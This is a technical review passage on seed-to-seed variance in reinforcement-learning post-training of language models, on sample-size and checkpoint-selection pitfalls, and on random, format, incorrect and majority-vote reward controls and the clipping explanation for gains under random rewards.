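Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, trained code models at 7B and 32B with three versions of a reward and three seeds for each. On the LiveCodeBench programming test, the standard deviation between seeds was about 0.7 to 1.0 points at 7B and at most 0.5 at 32B. More detailed measures varied more. In one 32B condition, the share of hard problems that got an incorrect program had a standard deviation of 3.3 points.

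Repeated runs of models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters vary by similar amounts when scores are averaged over several benchmarks. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports such runs for mathematics, and *QLPO* (2026) reports them for a method that shortens responses. *SD-Search* (2026), *Search-E1* (2026) and *Dr. Free* (2026) report them for search agents, which look up documents before answering.

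| Source | Model | Training runs | Standard deviation of the average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Illusion of Diversity* | 1.5B, GRPO | 3 | 0.46 points |
| *QLPO* | Qwen2.5-3B, GRPO | 3 | 0.7 points |
| *SD-Search* | Qwen2.5-3B | 5 | 0.8 points |
| *Search-E1* | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, GRPO only | 3 | 0.7 points |
| *Dr. Free* | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 3 | 0.63 points |
| *Dr. Free* | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3 | 0.08 points |

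Scores on single benchmarks vary more than these averages. In *Search-E1*, the standard deviation ranged from 0.6 points on a large test to 2.6 on a test with 125 questions. In *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), three GRPO runs scored 26.5%, 24.2% and 24.6% on AIME 2024, even with 16 responses per question, while their six-benchmark averages stayed within 0.7 points of each other.

Three runs also give a poor estimate of the standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, an observed value of 0.7 points from three runs is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.4 to 4.4. Such estimates can differ widely. *PRIOR* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 0.19 points for three runs from one fine-tuned starting point and 1.08 for three from another, with the same 7B model and reinforcement learning.

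Results vary much more between runs in some set-ups. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, trained the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model on GSM8K. With three worked examples in the prompt, two seeds ended at 47.0% and 50.3% with sampled responses. With only the question in the prompt, two shorter runs ended at 8.9% and 1.3% under greedy decoding. These two runs began with an average of about 0.6 correct responses per batch of 256, so their early updates depended on which few responses were correct. Results can also vary widely between runs trained on random rewards.

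A standard deviation is misleading when runs either succeed or fail outright. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) trained computer-using agents on three separate draws of data with eight training seeds each. In one setting, each run had about a 30% chance of ending in a failure mode, but a statistical test on five seeds could not detect that the outcomes fell into two groups. The training seed accounted for at most 10% of the variance, so changing only the seed would have missed most of the variation.

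Differences between runs can also come from the test rather than the training. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) sorted questions by difficulty from 32 sampled responses each. Repeating the test on one fixed checkpoint reproduced about 81% of the disagreement seen between training seeds. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) compared three nearly identical 8B runs and tested one checkpoint twice. It likewise attributes most of the variation on individual benchmarks to sampling. Testing a checkpoint several times makes it possible to subtract this part:

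$$\sigma_\text{training}^2 = \sigma_\text{observed}^2 - \sigma_\text{retest}^2$$

If runs differ with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, and repeated tests of one checkpoint with 1.0, the training itself contributes about 0.7.

Small variation between runs can reverse a small gain. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compared a new method with GRPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using AIME questions. With the main experiment's seed, the new method scored 8.6% on pass@1 and GRPO scored 7.6%. With the other two seeds, the new method trailed by 0.1 and 0.5 points, so its average advantage was about 0.1 points. Its advantage in pass@256 was more reliable, ranging from 2.3 to 4.4 points across the three seeds.

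A significance test on the questions does not account for variation between training runs. *Perturb the Thought, Not the Pixels* (2026) found a gain with a p-value of 0.0007 on one training seed and 0.090 on another, and notes that tests on single runs compare particular checkpoints. To draw a conclusion about the method, a researcher can treat each training run as one observation. *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026) does this for a 9B model. With three shared seeds, the new method beat DAPO by 3.24, 3.70 and 2.50 points, a mean of 3.15 with a standard error of 0.61/√3 = 0.35. With only three observations, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 4.30 instead of 1.96, so the interval runs from 1.64 to 4.65 points.

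Using the same seeds for both methods sometimes makes the comparison much more precise. In *The Illusion of Diversity*, the paired gains at 1.5B were 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points. Their standard deviation was 0.17, compared with the 0.76 expected if the two sets of runs were unrelated. But in the 9B comparison with DAPO, the paired gains varied slightly more than expected for unrelated runs. A shared seed can fix the order of the questions, but the two models soon sample different responses.

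### Picking the best checkpoint or seed

Suppose that training has no effect, and a researcher tests ten checkpoints once each on AIME 2024. Hochlehnert and colleagues found a standard deviation of 4.8 points between tests of R1-Distill-1.5B. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best checkpoint will score about 7.4 points too high. If the researcher compares that score with a single test of the untrained model, the 7.4 points will look like a gain from training.

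| Number of scores to choose from | Average excess of the best score, in standard deviations | Excess if the standard deviation is 1 point | Excess if it is 4.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.8 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.2 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.5 | 7.4 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 1.9 | 9.0 |

The same calculation applies to picking the best of several training seeds. Picking the best of several neighbouring checkpoints also overestimates the score, but by less, because their scores are correlated.

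*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a search-agent checkpoint that looked best on about 36 questions per dataset. It scored 66.7% on TriviaQA and 41.7% on Natural Questions, but only 55.6% and 35.0% on 500-question samples. In Hou's longer GSM8K runs, one seed peaked at 55.3% and ended 3.3 points lower, while the other reached its highest score at the last step, so reporting the peak would have favoured the first seed.

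A researcher can avoid this error by fixing the training step in advance or by choosing the checkpoint on separate questions. Either way, the control run needs the same rule. *DyJR* (2026) had no separate validation questions and tested checkpoints every 80 steps on its six benchmarks. It acknowledges that this can bias results upward. In its repeated-run comparison, however, the last checkpoint was also the best in every run, so choosing the best one made no difference there. For training seeds, the remedy is to report the average and every individual score.

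Trying many rewards or settings and reporting only the best creates the same problem. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, corrects for this by tightening the significance threshold as the number of comparisons grows. It can also account for grouped questions and estimate how many questions a test needs.

### How many training runs are enough

The number of runs depends on the size of the claimed gain and the standard deviation between runs. Verma uses the standard formula for comparing two training methods:

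$$S \approx \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2} \approx \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

Each method needs $S$ runs for a test at the 5% level to detect a true gain of $\Delta$ 80% of the time, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs. Halving the gain quadruples the number of runs needed.

| True gain | $\sigma$ = 1 point | $\sigma$ = 2 points | $\sigma$ = 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
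| 2 points | 4 | 16 | 99 |
| 3 points | 2 | 7 | 44 |
| 5 points | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The formula underestimates the number of runs needed when that number is small, and adding two runs to any entry below ten roughly corrects this. Verma measured a standard deviation of about 5 points, while most of the repeated-run studies found 1 point or less. Researchers therefore have to measure $\sigma$ in their own set-up or take a cautious value from very similar experiments. $\sigma$ must be the spread between independent runs, and Verma warns against using the fluctuation between checkpoints of one run or the sampling error of the test instead.

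*Spurious Rewards* reports a 7.7-point advantage for correct over random rewards. Three runs with each type of reward would be enough to confirm that advantage if the standard deviation between runs were 1 point, but the corrected formula gives nine runs of each if it were 5 points.

If both methods use the same seeds, the variance of the paired differences replaces $2\sigma^2$ and may be much smaller. A comparison with the untrained model needs about half as many runs because only the trained model varies between training runs.

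A single run of each method can be enough evidence for a large gain if repeated runs of a very similar set-up have established $\sigma$, the standard deviation of scores between runs. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 1.41$\sigma$, so the observed gain should exceed 1.96 × 1.41$\sigma$, or about 2.8$\sigma$. That is 2.8 points if $\sigma$ is 1 point and 14 points if $\sigma$ is 5. This holds only if the researcher chose the run and the checkpoint without looking at the test scores, and if runs of this kind are not prone to outright failure.

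Narrower claims need less evidence. Someone deciding whether to use a particular checkpoint needs only enough questions and responses to measure that checkpoint, because other runs of the recipe don't affect that decision. One run can also show that something is possible, such as accuracy rising under a random reward, provided the rise is too large for test noise or selection to explain. Estimating how often accuracy rises, and by how much it typically does, takes several runs.

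## Replacing the reward with random, format-only, incorrect and majority-vote rewards

Repeating the tests and training runs can show that a gain is too large to be chance, but not what caused it. To find the cause, a researcher trains the same starting model again, changing only the reward. Each version of the reward is one arm of the experiment. If a reward that ignores correctness raises the score as much as the real reward does, the model didn't need the real reward's information to improve that much.

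### Five rewards for one model

In *Spurious Rewards*, the best-known experiment of this kind, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 300 steps with five rewards. The training questions came from the DeepScaleR data set. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

| Reward | A response earns 1 if | Final score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | its answer matches the answer key | 78.5% | +29.1 |
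| Majority vote | its answer matches the most common of 64 answers from the untrained model | 76.5% | +27.1 |
| Incorrect | its answer matches a majority answer that disagrees with the key | 73.5% | +24.1 |
| Random | a coin toss comes up heads | 70.8% | +21.4 |
| Format | it contains at least one answer box with something in it | 63.2% | +13.8 |

The February 2026 revision repeats the gains for correct and random rewards. The other three gains come from the June 2025 version.

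Each step used 64 questions with 16 rollouts per question, so a full run generated about 307,000 rollouts. The learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁷, and there was no KL penalty. The random arm also worked when the chance of a reward was 0.7, 0.3 or even 0.001, though at different speeds. At 0.001, about 98% of questions have no rewarded rollout, so each step updates the model on roughly one of the 64 questions.

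The ranking of the arms depends on when training stops. At step 150, the format arm had reached 71.4%, 6.4 points above the random arm's 65.0%. By step 300, the format arm had fallen to 63.2% and the random arm had risen to 70.8%, putting the random arm 7.6 points ahead. The other three arms changed by 0.3 points or less over the same period.

### What the replacement rewards still teach

Of the four replacement rewards, only the random one contains no information about the response. The other three favour some responses over others, and a researcher has to know which responses each one favours before using it as a control.

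The format reward favours parsable answers. Qwen's system prompt includes an instruction to box the final answer, but Shao and colleagues could parse only 78.9% of the untrained model's answers. If the unparsed answers were as accurate as the rest, making them all parsable would raise accuracy from 49.4% to 49.4 / 0.789 = 62.6%, close to the format arm's final score. The match may be a coincidence, because this arm scored much higher at step 150. Shao and colleagues also doubt that format explains much of the performance. With irrelevant placeholder text in the prompt, the untrained model scored 68.8% even though only 84.1% of its answers were parsable.

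A majority-vote reward contains a lot of information about correctness, because a model's most common answer is often right. Even a wrong majority label can produce mostly accurate rewards. Suppose that three of 16 responses agree on a wrong answer and the other 13 are wrong in different ways. The reward is wrong for the three and accurate for the 13, so 81% of the rewards are accurate, but the update still makes the shared wrong answer more likely. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in reward programs, describes an experiment where only 37% of the majority labels were correct at the start of training but 92% of the rewards were. Such a high reward accuracy does not guarantee that the updates favor correct answers.

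The incorrect arm changes the training questions as well as the reward. Shao and colleagues kept only questions for which the untrained model's majority answer was wrong, and these are presumably harder than average. They suggest that wrong labels could still help because many are close to the right value, so the reward reinforces largely sound reasoning. The reward may also work partly like a format reward, because a response must contain an extractable answer to match any label.

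Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked 20 of the supposedly incorrect labels by hand and found that eight were correct. Some questions had several valid answers, but the key listed only one. In other cases, the checker missed an equivalent way of writing the answer. Zhu and Kang then screened the whole set with GPT-5 models and manual checks, removed 16.4% of it, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining 12,769 questions.

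With these labels, the model scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than with clean labels, and no higher than with a format reward. The corresponding gap between correct and incorrect rewards in *Spurious Rewards* is 5.0 points. That gap may be smaller because the original set contained correct labels, but Zhu and Kang also used a learning rate ten times as high. Measuring the effect of the cleaning alone would require training on the original and cleaned labels under the same settings.

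Two other controls sound similar but work differently. Zhu and Kang also replaced each reference answer with a random whole number from 1 to 1,000, and the model ended 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting scores. A coin toss rewards about half of all responses, whereas a random answer key rewards only the few that happen to contain the chosen number. *Reasoning or Memorization?* includes an inverted reward, which gives 1 to every wrong answer and 0 to every correct one. Under GRPO, this reverses the sign of every advantage, so rollouts that had +1.73 and −0.58 under correct rewards get −1.73 and +0.58.

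### Code reasoning

Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to the model's use of Python code. Before this training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B already wrote code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run it. In one answer, the untrained model writes a program for the distance between two points, gives the program's output as 10.816653826391969, and concludes that the answer is 3√13. The model generated those digits itself, and the number is right. Shao and colleagues conjecture that the model saw many such solutions in pretraining. When they retold a problem as a different story, the model stopped using code.

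Under the majority-vote, format and incorrect rewards, the share of answers containing code rose to about 90% within 15 steps. Under random rewards, it rose more slowly and eventually reached 95.6%. Under correct rewards, it also rose sharply at first, but then fell as the model got better at solving problems in ordinary language.

To see where the gains came from, Shao and colleagues sorted the 500 test questions by whether the model used code before and after training. On average, 58.3% of the gain came from questions where the model switched from ordinary language to code. That figure is an average over the five rewards, and their counts at step 150 give very different percentages for each:

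| Reward | Answers with code at step 150 | Net gain in correct answers | Gain from answers that switched to code | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 47% | 144 | 36 | 25% |
| Majority vote | 72% | 135 | 68 | 50% |
| Incorrect | 86% | 121 | 71 | 59% |
| Format | 93% | 110 | 83 | 75% |
| Random | 82% | 78 | 64 | 82% |

The less a reward has to do with correctness, the more of its gain comes from questions where the model switched to code. With correct rewards, the largest part of the gain (62 of 144 questions) came from questions that the model answered in ordinary language both before and after training.

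These percentages don't measure how much of the gain code itself caused. An answer that switched to code may also have become easier to parse or stopped repeating itself. In the random arm, accuracy on the switched questions rose from 23.9% to 69.0%, above the 60.9% the untrained model scored on its answers with code. Accuracy also rose from 45.5% to 93.9% on the 33 questions that the model answered in ordinary language both times.

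### Adding and removing Python

Shao and colleagues tested whether code causes the higher accuracy by making untrained models begin every response with a sentence introducing a Python solution.

| Model | Answers with code, normal prompt | Score, normal prompt | Score, forced Python | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6% | 36.2% | 60.4% | +24.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 49.4% | 64.4% | +15.0 |
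| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% | 3.0% | 13.0% | +10.0 |
| OLMo2-7B | 0% | 9.0% | 7.8% | −1.2 |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.4% | 18.6% | −2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 41.6% | 22.2% | −19.4 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 36.8% | 15.2% | −21.6 |
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 0% | 36.8% | 8.2% | −28.6 |

Adding one sentence to the prompt to force the use of Python raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score to 64.4%, slightly above the 63.2% it reached after training with the format-only reward. Forcing Python helped both Qwen2.5-Math models, which already used code well, and Qwen2.5-1.5B, which had written no code before and started at 3.0%. It lowered the score of every other model, more than halving the scores of both Llama models. Shao and colleagues also trained models with a reward of 1 for any response containing the word "python". After 20 steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B used code in over 99% of its answers. Both Qwen2.5-Math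 models improved at least as much as they had with the prompt, while other models improved little.

The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B shows the opposite pattern. Before training, it scored 39.9% on answers with code and 61.5% on answers without. After training with rewards that changed its strategy, 93.9% of its average gain came from questions where it stopped using code. The same reward can therefore raise accuracy in two Qwen models while increasing the use of code in one and decreasing it in the other.

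In a final set of runs, Shao and colleagues rewarded a response only if it met the original condition and contained no Python. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the format reward stopped helping. The incorrect reward still raised accuracy on MATH-500 by as much as before, but it helped less on the harder AMC and AIME questions. Correct rewards still raised accuracy, so their benefit goes beyond encouraging code. OLMo2-7B-SFT had become worse under the plain format and incorrect rewards, but when Python no longer earned a reward, it gained 8.9 points with the format reward and 5.5 with the incorrect reward.

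The failure of the format reward in these runs doesn't prove that all of its gain came from code. The untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored only 28.0% on answers without code. If the penalty made the model abandon code, its answers in ordinary language would have to become much more accurate to keep its score near 49.4%. Because the penalty forces the model into a different behaviour, these runs can't show what training would have done if the use of code had stayed the same.

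Training can also bring out habits other than using code. A reward for avoiding heavy repetition, which gave 0 to any response that repeated a string more than ten times, improved both Qwen2.5-Math models and did little or nothing for the others.

### Newer questions and other models

The replacement rewards did much worse on new questions. On AIME 2024, correct rewards added 15.3 points to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score, the format reward added 10.3, and the incorrect and random rewards added 10.2 each. On AIME 2025, which appeared after every model in the study was released, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Shao and colleagues caution that AIME differences below about 2 points may be meaningless. They suggest that the 2025 questions are less like Qwen's pretraining data, so the model has less existing knowledge to bring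 out. The same pattern could also arise if the model had memorized older test questions.

Other model families responded differently. OLMo2-7B improved substantially only with correct rewards. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct improved with rewards that contain information about correctness but got no real benefit from the random, format and incorrect rewards. Within the Qwen family, the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved with every reward except the random one. Models already trained with reinforcement learning, such as Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, barely improved with any reward, including the correct one.

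Gains under random rewards have also been reported outside the Qwen family. Mao and colleagues found large gains on synthetic arithmetic with OLMo-2 checkpoints, and Gupta and Joshi also note gains in non-Qwen models. Still, Qwen's dominance makes published results hard to generalize. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a model, 44 use a Qwen model.

### Dividing the gain into three parts

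The usual way to use a random-reward control is to subtract its score from the score with correct rewards. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the difference is 7.7 points. Gao (2026), in *What Does “True Minus Random” Estimate?*, argues that this difference mixes the benefit of reinforcing the model's most common answer with the benefit of having an answer key. Adding a majority-vote arm separates the two:

$$a_T - a_F = (a_R - a_F) + (a_M - a_R) + (a_T - a_M)$$

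Here $a_F$ is the accuracy of the untrained model, and $a_R$, $a_M$ and $a_T$ are the accuracies after training with random, majority-vote and correct rewards. The equation always holds, because the intermediate terms cancel. Applied to the five-reward experiment, it divides the gain of 29.1 points into 21.4, 5.7 and 2.0:

- Training with random rewards added 21.4 points.
- Replacing random rewards with the majority vote added 5.7 more.
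- Replacing the majority vote with the answer key added the last 2.0.

By this measure, training with an answer key adds little to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500. With 500 questions, the standard error of the difference between two such models' scores is about 1.9 points, so the last 2.0 points could be noise. The 21.4 points depend on the disputed starting score of 49.4%, but the other two parts do not.

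Gao calls the three parts the null effect, elicitation and reward design, but these names can mislead. The 21.4 points from random rewards are probably elicitation too, since random rewards carry no information about correctness. The part called reward design is the extra gain from using an answer key instead of the model's own majority vote, which can include further elicitation as well as new ability.

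Most of Gao's evidence comes from a simulator with no language model. The simulator represents each problem by a single number, the probability that the model's most common answer is correct. The table compares three of the simulated settings with the real Qwen results at two points in training.

| Case | Starting score | Random minus start | Majority vote minus random | Correct minus majority vote |
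|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, step 150 | 49.4% | +15.6 | +11.4 | +1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, step 300 | 49.4% | +21.4 | +5.7 | +2.0 |
| Simulator, most common answer right 80% of the time | 76.2% | −0.2 | +11.6 | +0.7 |
| Simulator, right 50% of the time | 44.4% | 0.0 | +7.9 | +20.7 |
| Simulator, right 20% of the time | 16.9% | −0.3 | −7.6 | +26.9 |

Random rewards never change accuracy by more than 0.3 points in the simulator, but they account for most of the gain in the real model. The simulator cannot reproduce this effect because it leaves out the answer formats and solution styles through which real models can improve.

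Gao's "re-audits" of published results are weak evidence about real models because they apply the method to simulated stand-ins for Qwen-Math and for Llama and OLMo, not to the published scores. The Qwen-like stand-in starts at 76.3%, compared with 49.4% for the real model. Gao concludes that elicitation makes up 98% of its gain over random rewards, and this share must exceed 90% for a result to be called "elicitation-dominated". The real scores give 5.7 / 7.7, or 74%, at step 300 and 86% at step 150, both below that threshold.

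Gao also trained two real models with GRPO for 80 steps on GSM8K and tested them on 50 questions. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct answered 22 correctly before training, 22 after random rewards, 24 after majority-vote rewards and 29 after correct rewards. The corresponding scores for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct were 25, 24, 23 and 26. Gao takes the results as confirmation that majority voting helps models with strong prior ability and hurts weak ones. But compared with random rewards, majority voting gave Qwen only two more correct answers and Llama one fewer, and Llama, the supposedly weaker model, had the higher score before training.

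### Why the parts depend on the starting model

The simulator illustrates that the effect of majority voting plausibly depends on whether the model's most common answer is usually right. If it is, rewarding that answer makes the model more accurate, and an answer key adds little. If it is usually wrong, majority voting reinforces errors, and the answer key has to make up for the lost accuracy. The same model can show the first effect on easy questions and the second on hard ones.

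The benefit of a format reward depends on how often the untrained model already writes readable answers. A random reward can help only if it happens to favour useful behaviour, such as Qwen2.5-Math-7B's use of code. Correct rewards can help only if the model succeeds at least occasionally.

Starting accuracy alone does not predict these effects. Mao and colleagues compared an OLMo-2 checkpoint from the end of pretraining with one that had seen 5 billion more tokens of selected, higher-quality text. In each comparison, they trained both checkpoints 16 times on the same stored rollouts with the same random rewards. With rollouts from the later checkpoint, the later checkpoint gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. With rollouts from the earlier checkpoint, the later one gained 4.5 and the earlier one gained 0.6. Since the training data was the same for both, the difference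 came from the models. A control result from one checkpoint may therefore not hold even for another checkpoint of the same model.

### Running the arms

Each pair of arms answers a different question, and few experiments need all of them.

| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Random with untrained | The effect of training without information about correctness |
| Format with untrained | The effect of rewarding readable answers |
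| Majority vote with random | What the model's own most common answer adds |
| Correct with majority vote | What an answer key adds to that |
| Incorrect with format | Whether plausible wrong labels do more than improve the format |
| New reward with any of these | What the new reward adds to the cheaper one |

A paper that proposes a new reward needs at least the random and format-only arms. If the new reward uses the model's own confidence or agreement, the majority-vote arm is the closest competitor. The incorrect arm is the hardest to interpret. It requires a check that the labels are wrong and a correct-reward run on the same subset of questions.

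The arms should share the starting checkpoint, training questions, prompt, number of rollouts, learning rate, clipping, number of steps and training seeds. If the researcher tunes the learning rate for the new reward, each control needs the same amount of tuning. The arms must also use the same rule for discarding questions, although it may remove different questions in each arm. For example, a filter that drops questions whose rollouts all receive the same reward removes almost nothing from a coin-toss arm but many easy questions from the arm that rewards correct answers.

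Shuffling the correct rewards within each group gives a closer control than assigning rewards by coin toss. If three of 16 rollouts are correct, three randomly chosen rollouts get the reward. This keeps the mix of advantages that correct rewards would give and skips the same kinds of questions, but the reward within a group no longer depends on which answers are right. The number of rewards still comes from the answer key, so the shuffled reward is not strictly free of information.

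The ranking of format and random rewards reverses between checkpoints, so one checkpoint is not enough to describe the arms. A paper should show each arm's whole curve as well as its score at a step fixed in advance.

Three seeds per arm are a reasonable start, with more for the random arm if its results vary between seeds. If each run takes 24 hours on eight A100 GPUs, as in Shao and colleagues' experiment, four arms with three seeds each take 2,304 GPU-hours for one 7B model and 6,912 for three. A researcher with less computing power can test smaller models or run the random and format-only arms first. If either arm performs as well as the new reward, the comparisons that need more compute may be unnecessary.

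The combination of results suggests what to check next:

| Result | Likely meaning | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| All arms gain about as much as correct rewards | The gain does not depend on correctness | Better prompts for the untrained model |
| Format matches correct, random does nothing | Training mostly fixed the answer format | Both models' stored answers under one parser |
| Majority vote matches correct, and both beat random | The model's common answers were already good enough as labels | Harder questions, where they are more often wrong |
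| Majority vote lowers accuracy, correct raises it | The model's common answers are often wrong | The share of majority labels that match the key |
| Correct beats every other arm | Information about correctness produced the extra gain | New questions and pass@k |
| Random rewards help in some runs only | The effect depends on chance events in training | More seeds, with every score reported |
| No arm gains | The model has little left to gain, the questions are too hard, or the training code is faulty | The same code on a model known to improve |

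Shao and colleagues recommend testing across different model families and using spurious rewards as diagnostic controls. Qwen2.5-7B does not count as a second family for a method developed on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, because both are Qwen models. OLMo is a useful second family because its training data are public, and Llama is a useful third. Each model needs its own well-chosen prompt and control arms. Comparisons across families should use the new reward's advantage over those controls, since the raw gain also includes whatever the control training would have brought out. If that advantage appears on Qwen but disappears on Llama and OLMo, the evidence supports the method only on Qwen models.

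## Why random rewards can change accuracy

Coin-toss rewards added 21.4 points to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score, but not because the coin rewarded more correct answers than wrong ones. That happens whenever a model usually answers correctly, but Shao and colleagues point out that most of the unrewarded answers are then correct too. GRPO raises the probability of the rewarded answers and lowers that of the others, so correct answers gain nothing on average.

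Researchers still disagree about the right explanation. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open because the competing studies used different prompts, clipping and models.

### The average update is zero

The advantages in a GRPO group always sum to zero, because each one measures a distance from the group's average. When chance alone sets the rewards, every rollout has the same prospects, so all $G$ advantages have the same expected value. Equal numbers that sum to zero must all be zero:

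$$\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad G\,\mathbb{E}[A_i] = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \mathbb{E}[A_i] = 0.$$

The coin doesn't have to be fair. It only has to give every rollout the same chance of a reward.

A policy-gradient method multiplies each advantage by the parameter change that would make that rollout more likely. A random advantage is independent of the rollout, so the average of the product is the product of the averages:

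$$\mathbb{E}\left[A_i \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)\right] = \mathbb{E}[A_i]\;\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)\right] = 0.$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives response $y_i$ to question $x$. In Mao and colleagues' example with four rollouts, rewards of 1, 0, 1, 0 produce advantages of +1, −1, +1, −1. A fair coin is just as likely to give the opposite rewards, which reverse every sign, so the two possible updates cancel exactly.

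A real run makes only one of those two updates, so it drifts. If a marker moves one place left or right on each of 300 coin tosses, its average final position over many repetitions is the starting point, but in a single repetition it typically ends about 17 places away (√300). Similarly, a single random-reward run can end well above or below its starting accuracy even if average accuracy over many runs doesn't change.

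Accuracy averaged over many runs can also change. Mao and colleagues note that updates with an average of zero can still change average behaviour, because accuracy doesn't respond equally to opposite changes in the parameters. Suppose a small change in one direction would raise accuracy by 6 points and the same change in the other direction would lower it by 2. Choosing the direction by coin toss produces no average change in the parameters but raises accuracy by 2 points on average. With other numbers, average accuracy could fall. Optimizers such as AdamW also rescale each update using earlier gradients, so a zero average gradient does not guarantee a zero average step.

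Some drift may also be hard to reverse. In the random-reward runs by Shao and colleagues, accuracy fluctuated for a while, then rose and stayed high. It may have stayed high because once nearly all rollouts use the same strategy, few are left that use another strategy and could make it more likely again.

### Clipping and likely tokens

Shao and colleagues proposed that clipping gives random-reward training a consistent direction. Clipping matters when the model makes several updates on the same batch of rollouts. In their set-up, each step used a batch of 1,024 rollouts for eight updates, with 128 rollouts per update. At the first update, every token still has the probability it had during sampling. From the second update on, some tokens' probabilities have changed, and clipping can affect those tokens.

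The effect of clipping depends on the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability at sampling. With a limit of 20%, clipping removes gradients that would raise the ratio further once it is above 1.2 or lower it further once it is below 0.8, but keeps gradients that would move it back toward 1.

| Current ratio | Push if the advantage is positive | Push if the advantage is negative | Average push under random rewards |
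|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1.2 | None | Down | Down |
| Between 0.8 and 1.2 | Up | Down | None |
| Below 0.8 | Up | None | Up |

A token that started with a probability of 2% has limits of 1.6% and 2.4%. If it rises above 2.4%, clipping pushes it back down on average. A token that started at 85% has an upper limit of 102%, which it can't reach, so clipping never pushes it down, but does push it back up if it falls below 68%. Every token that starts above 83.3% also has an upper limit it can't reach. Shao and colleagues conclude that clipping shifts probability toward what the model already tends to write.

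For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, they argue, this means more Python and therefore higher accuracy. OLMo2-7B-SFT writes code in 98% of its answers, but only 21% of those are correct, compared with 40% of its answers in ordinary language, so making it rely more on code would not help.

The clipping limit slows the growth of an unlikely token's probability but does not prevent it. The limit resets after each round of sampling, so a token that reached it every time could go from 2% to 53% in 18 rounds. A token's probability can also pass the limit within a round, because updates for other tokens change the same parameters.

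To test this account, Shao and colleagues turned clipping off in three ways. They removed it from the training objective, used all 1,024 rollouts in a single update, or sampled only enough rollouts for one update. Over the 650 steps of the main comparison, accuracy and the use of code rose together only with clipping. The average probability of the sampled tokens also rose with clipping but stayed roughly constant without it.

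In repeated runs with other seeds, random rewards produced consistent gains when clipping was used. When clipping was removed from the objective, results varied enormously, and some runs reached high accuracy even though there was no meaningful gain on average. The two versions with one update per round stayed within a narrow range, but they made only an eighth as many updates, so they may have stayed flat because they had too little training. A fairer comparison would give every version the same number of updates.

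In 2025, Shao and colleagues offered clipping bias as a conjectured explanation and left the exact mechanism to later work. In the abstract of their February 2026 revision, they state more firmly that clipping can amplify behaviors from pretraining even without informative rewards.

### Comparing four algorithms

If part of the algorithm causes the gains, an algorithm without that part should not produce them. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tested this in 2025 by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with four algorithms:

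- RLOO compares each reward with the average of the other rewards in the group. It neither clips nor divides by the standard deviation, and its average update follows the true policy gradient.
- REBEL takes pairs of responses and fits the change in their relative probability to the difference in their rewards.
- PPO clips, and usually estimates advantages with a second trained model.
- GRPO clips, and uses the group's average and standard deviation instead.

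Under random rewards, PPO and GRPO changed accuracy considerably, in either direction. GRPO improved the model with one seed and made it worse with another. RLOO and REBEL left accuracy flat under random rewards and improved the model only when the rewards were correct.

Oertell and colleagues attribute the change in accuracy to shortcuts in PPO and GRPO, such as clipping and normalization. Their toy problem, in which GRPO drifted toward the likelier of two equally good options, supports this. If both options have the same distribution of rewards, dividing by the standard deviation cannot cause the drift, because the advantages still average zero for each option, so clipping is the likely cause.

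The language-model results are harder to interpret. A consistent bias toward the model's existing behavior should usually move accuracy in the same direction across seeds, but accuracy under GRPO rose with one seed and fell with another, a pattern that ordinary drift would also produce. Separating bias from drift requires averaging over many seeds.

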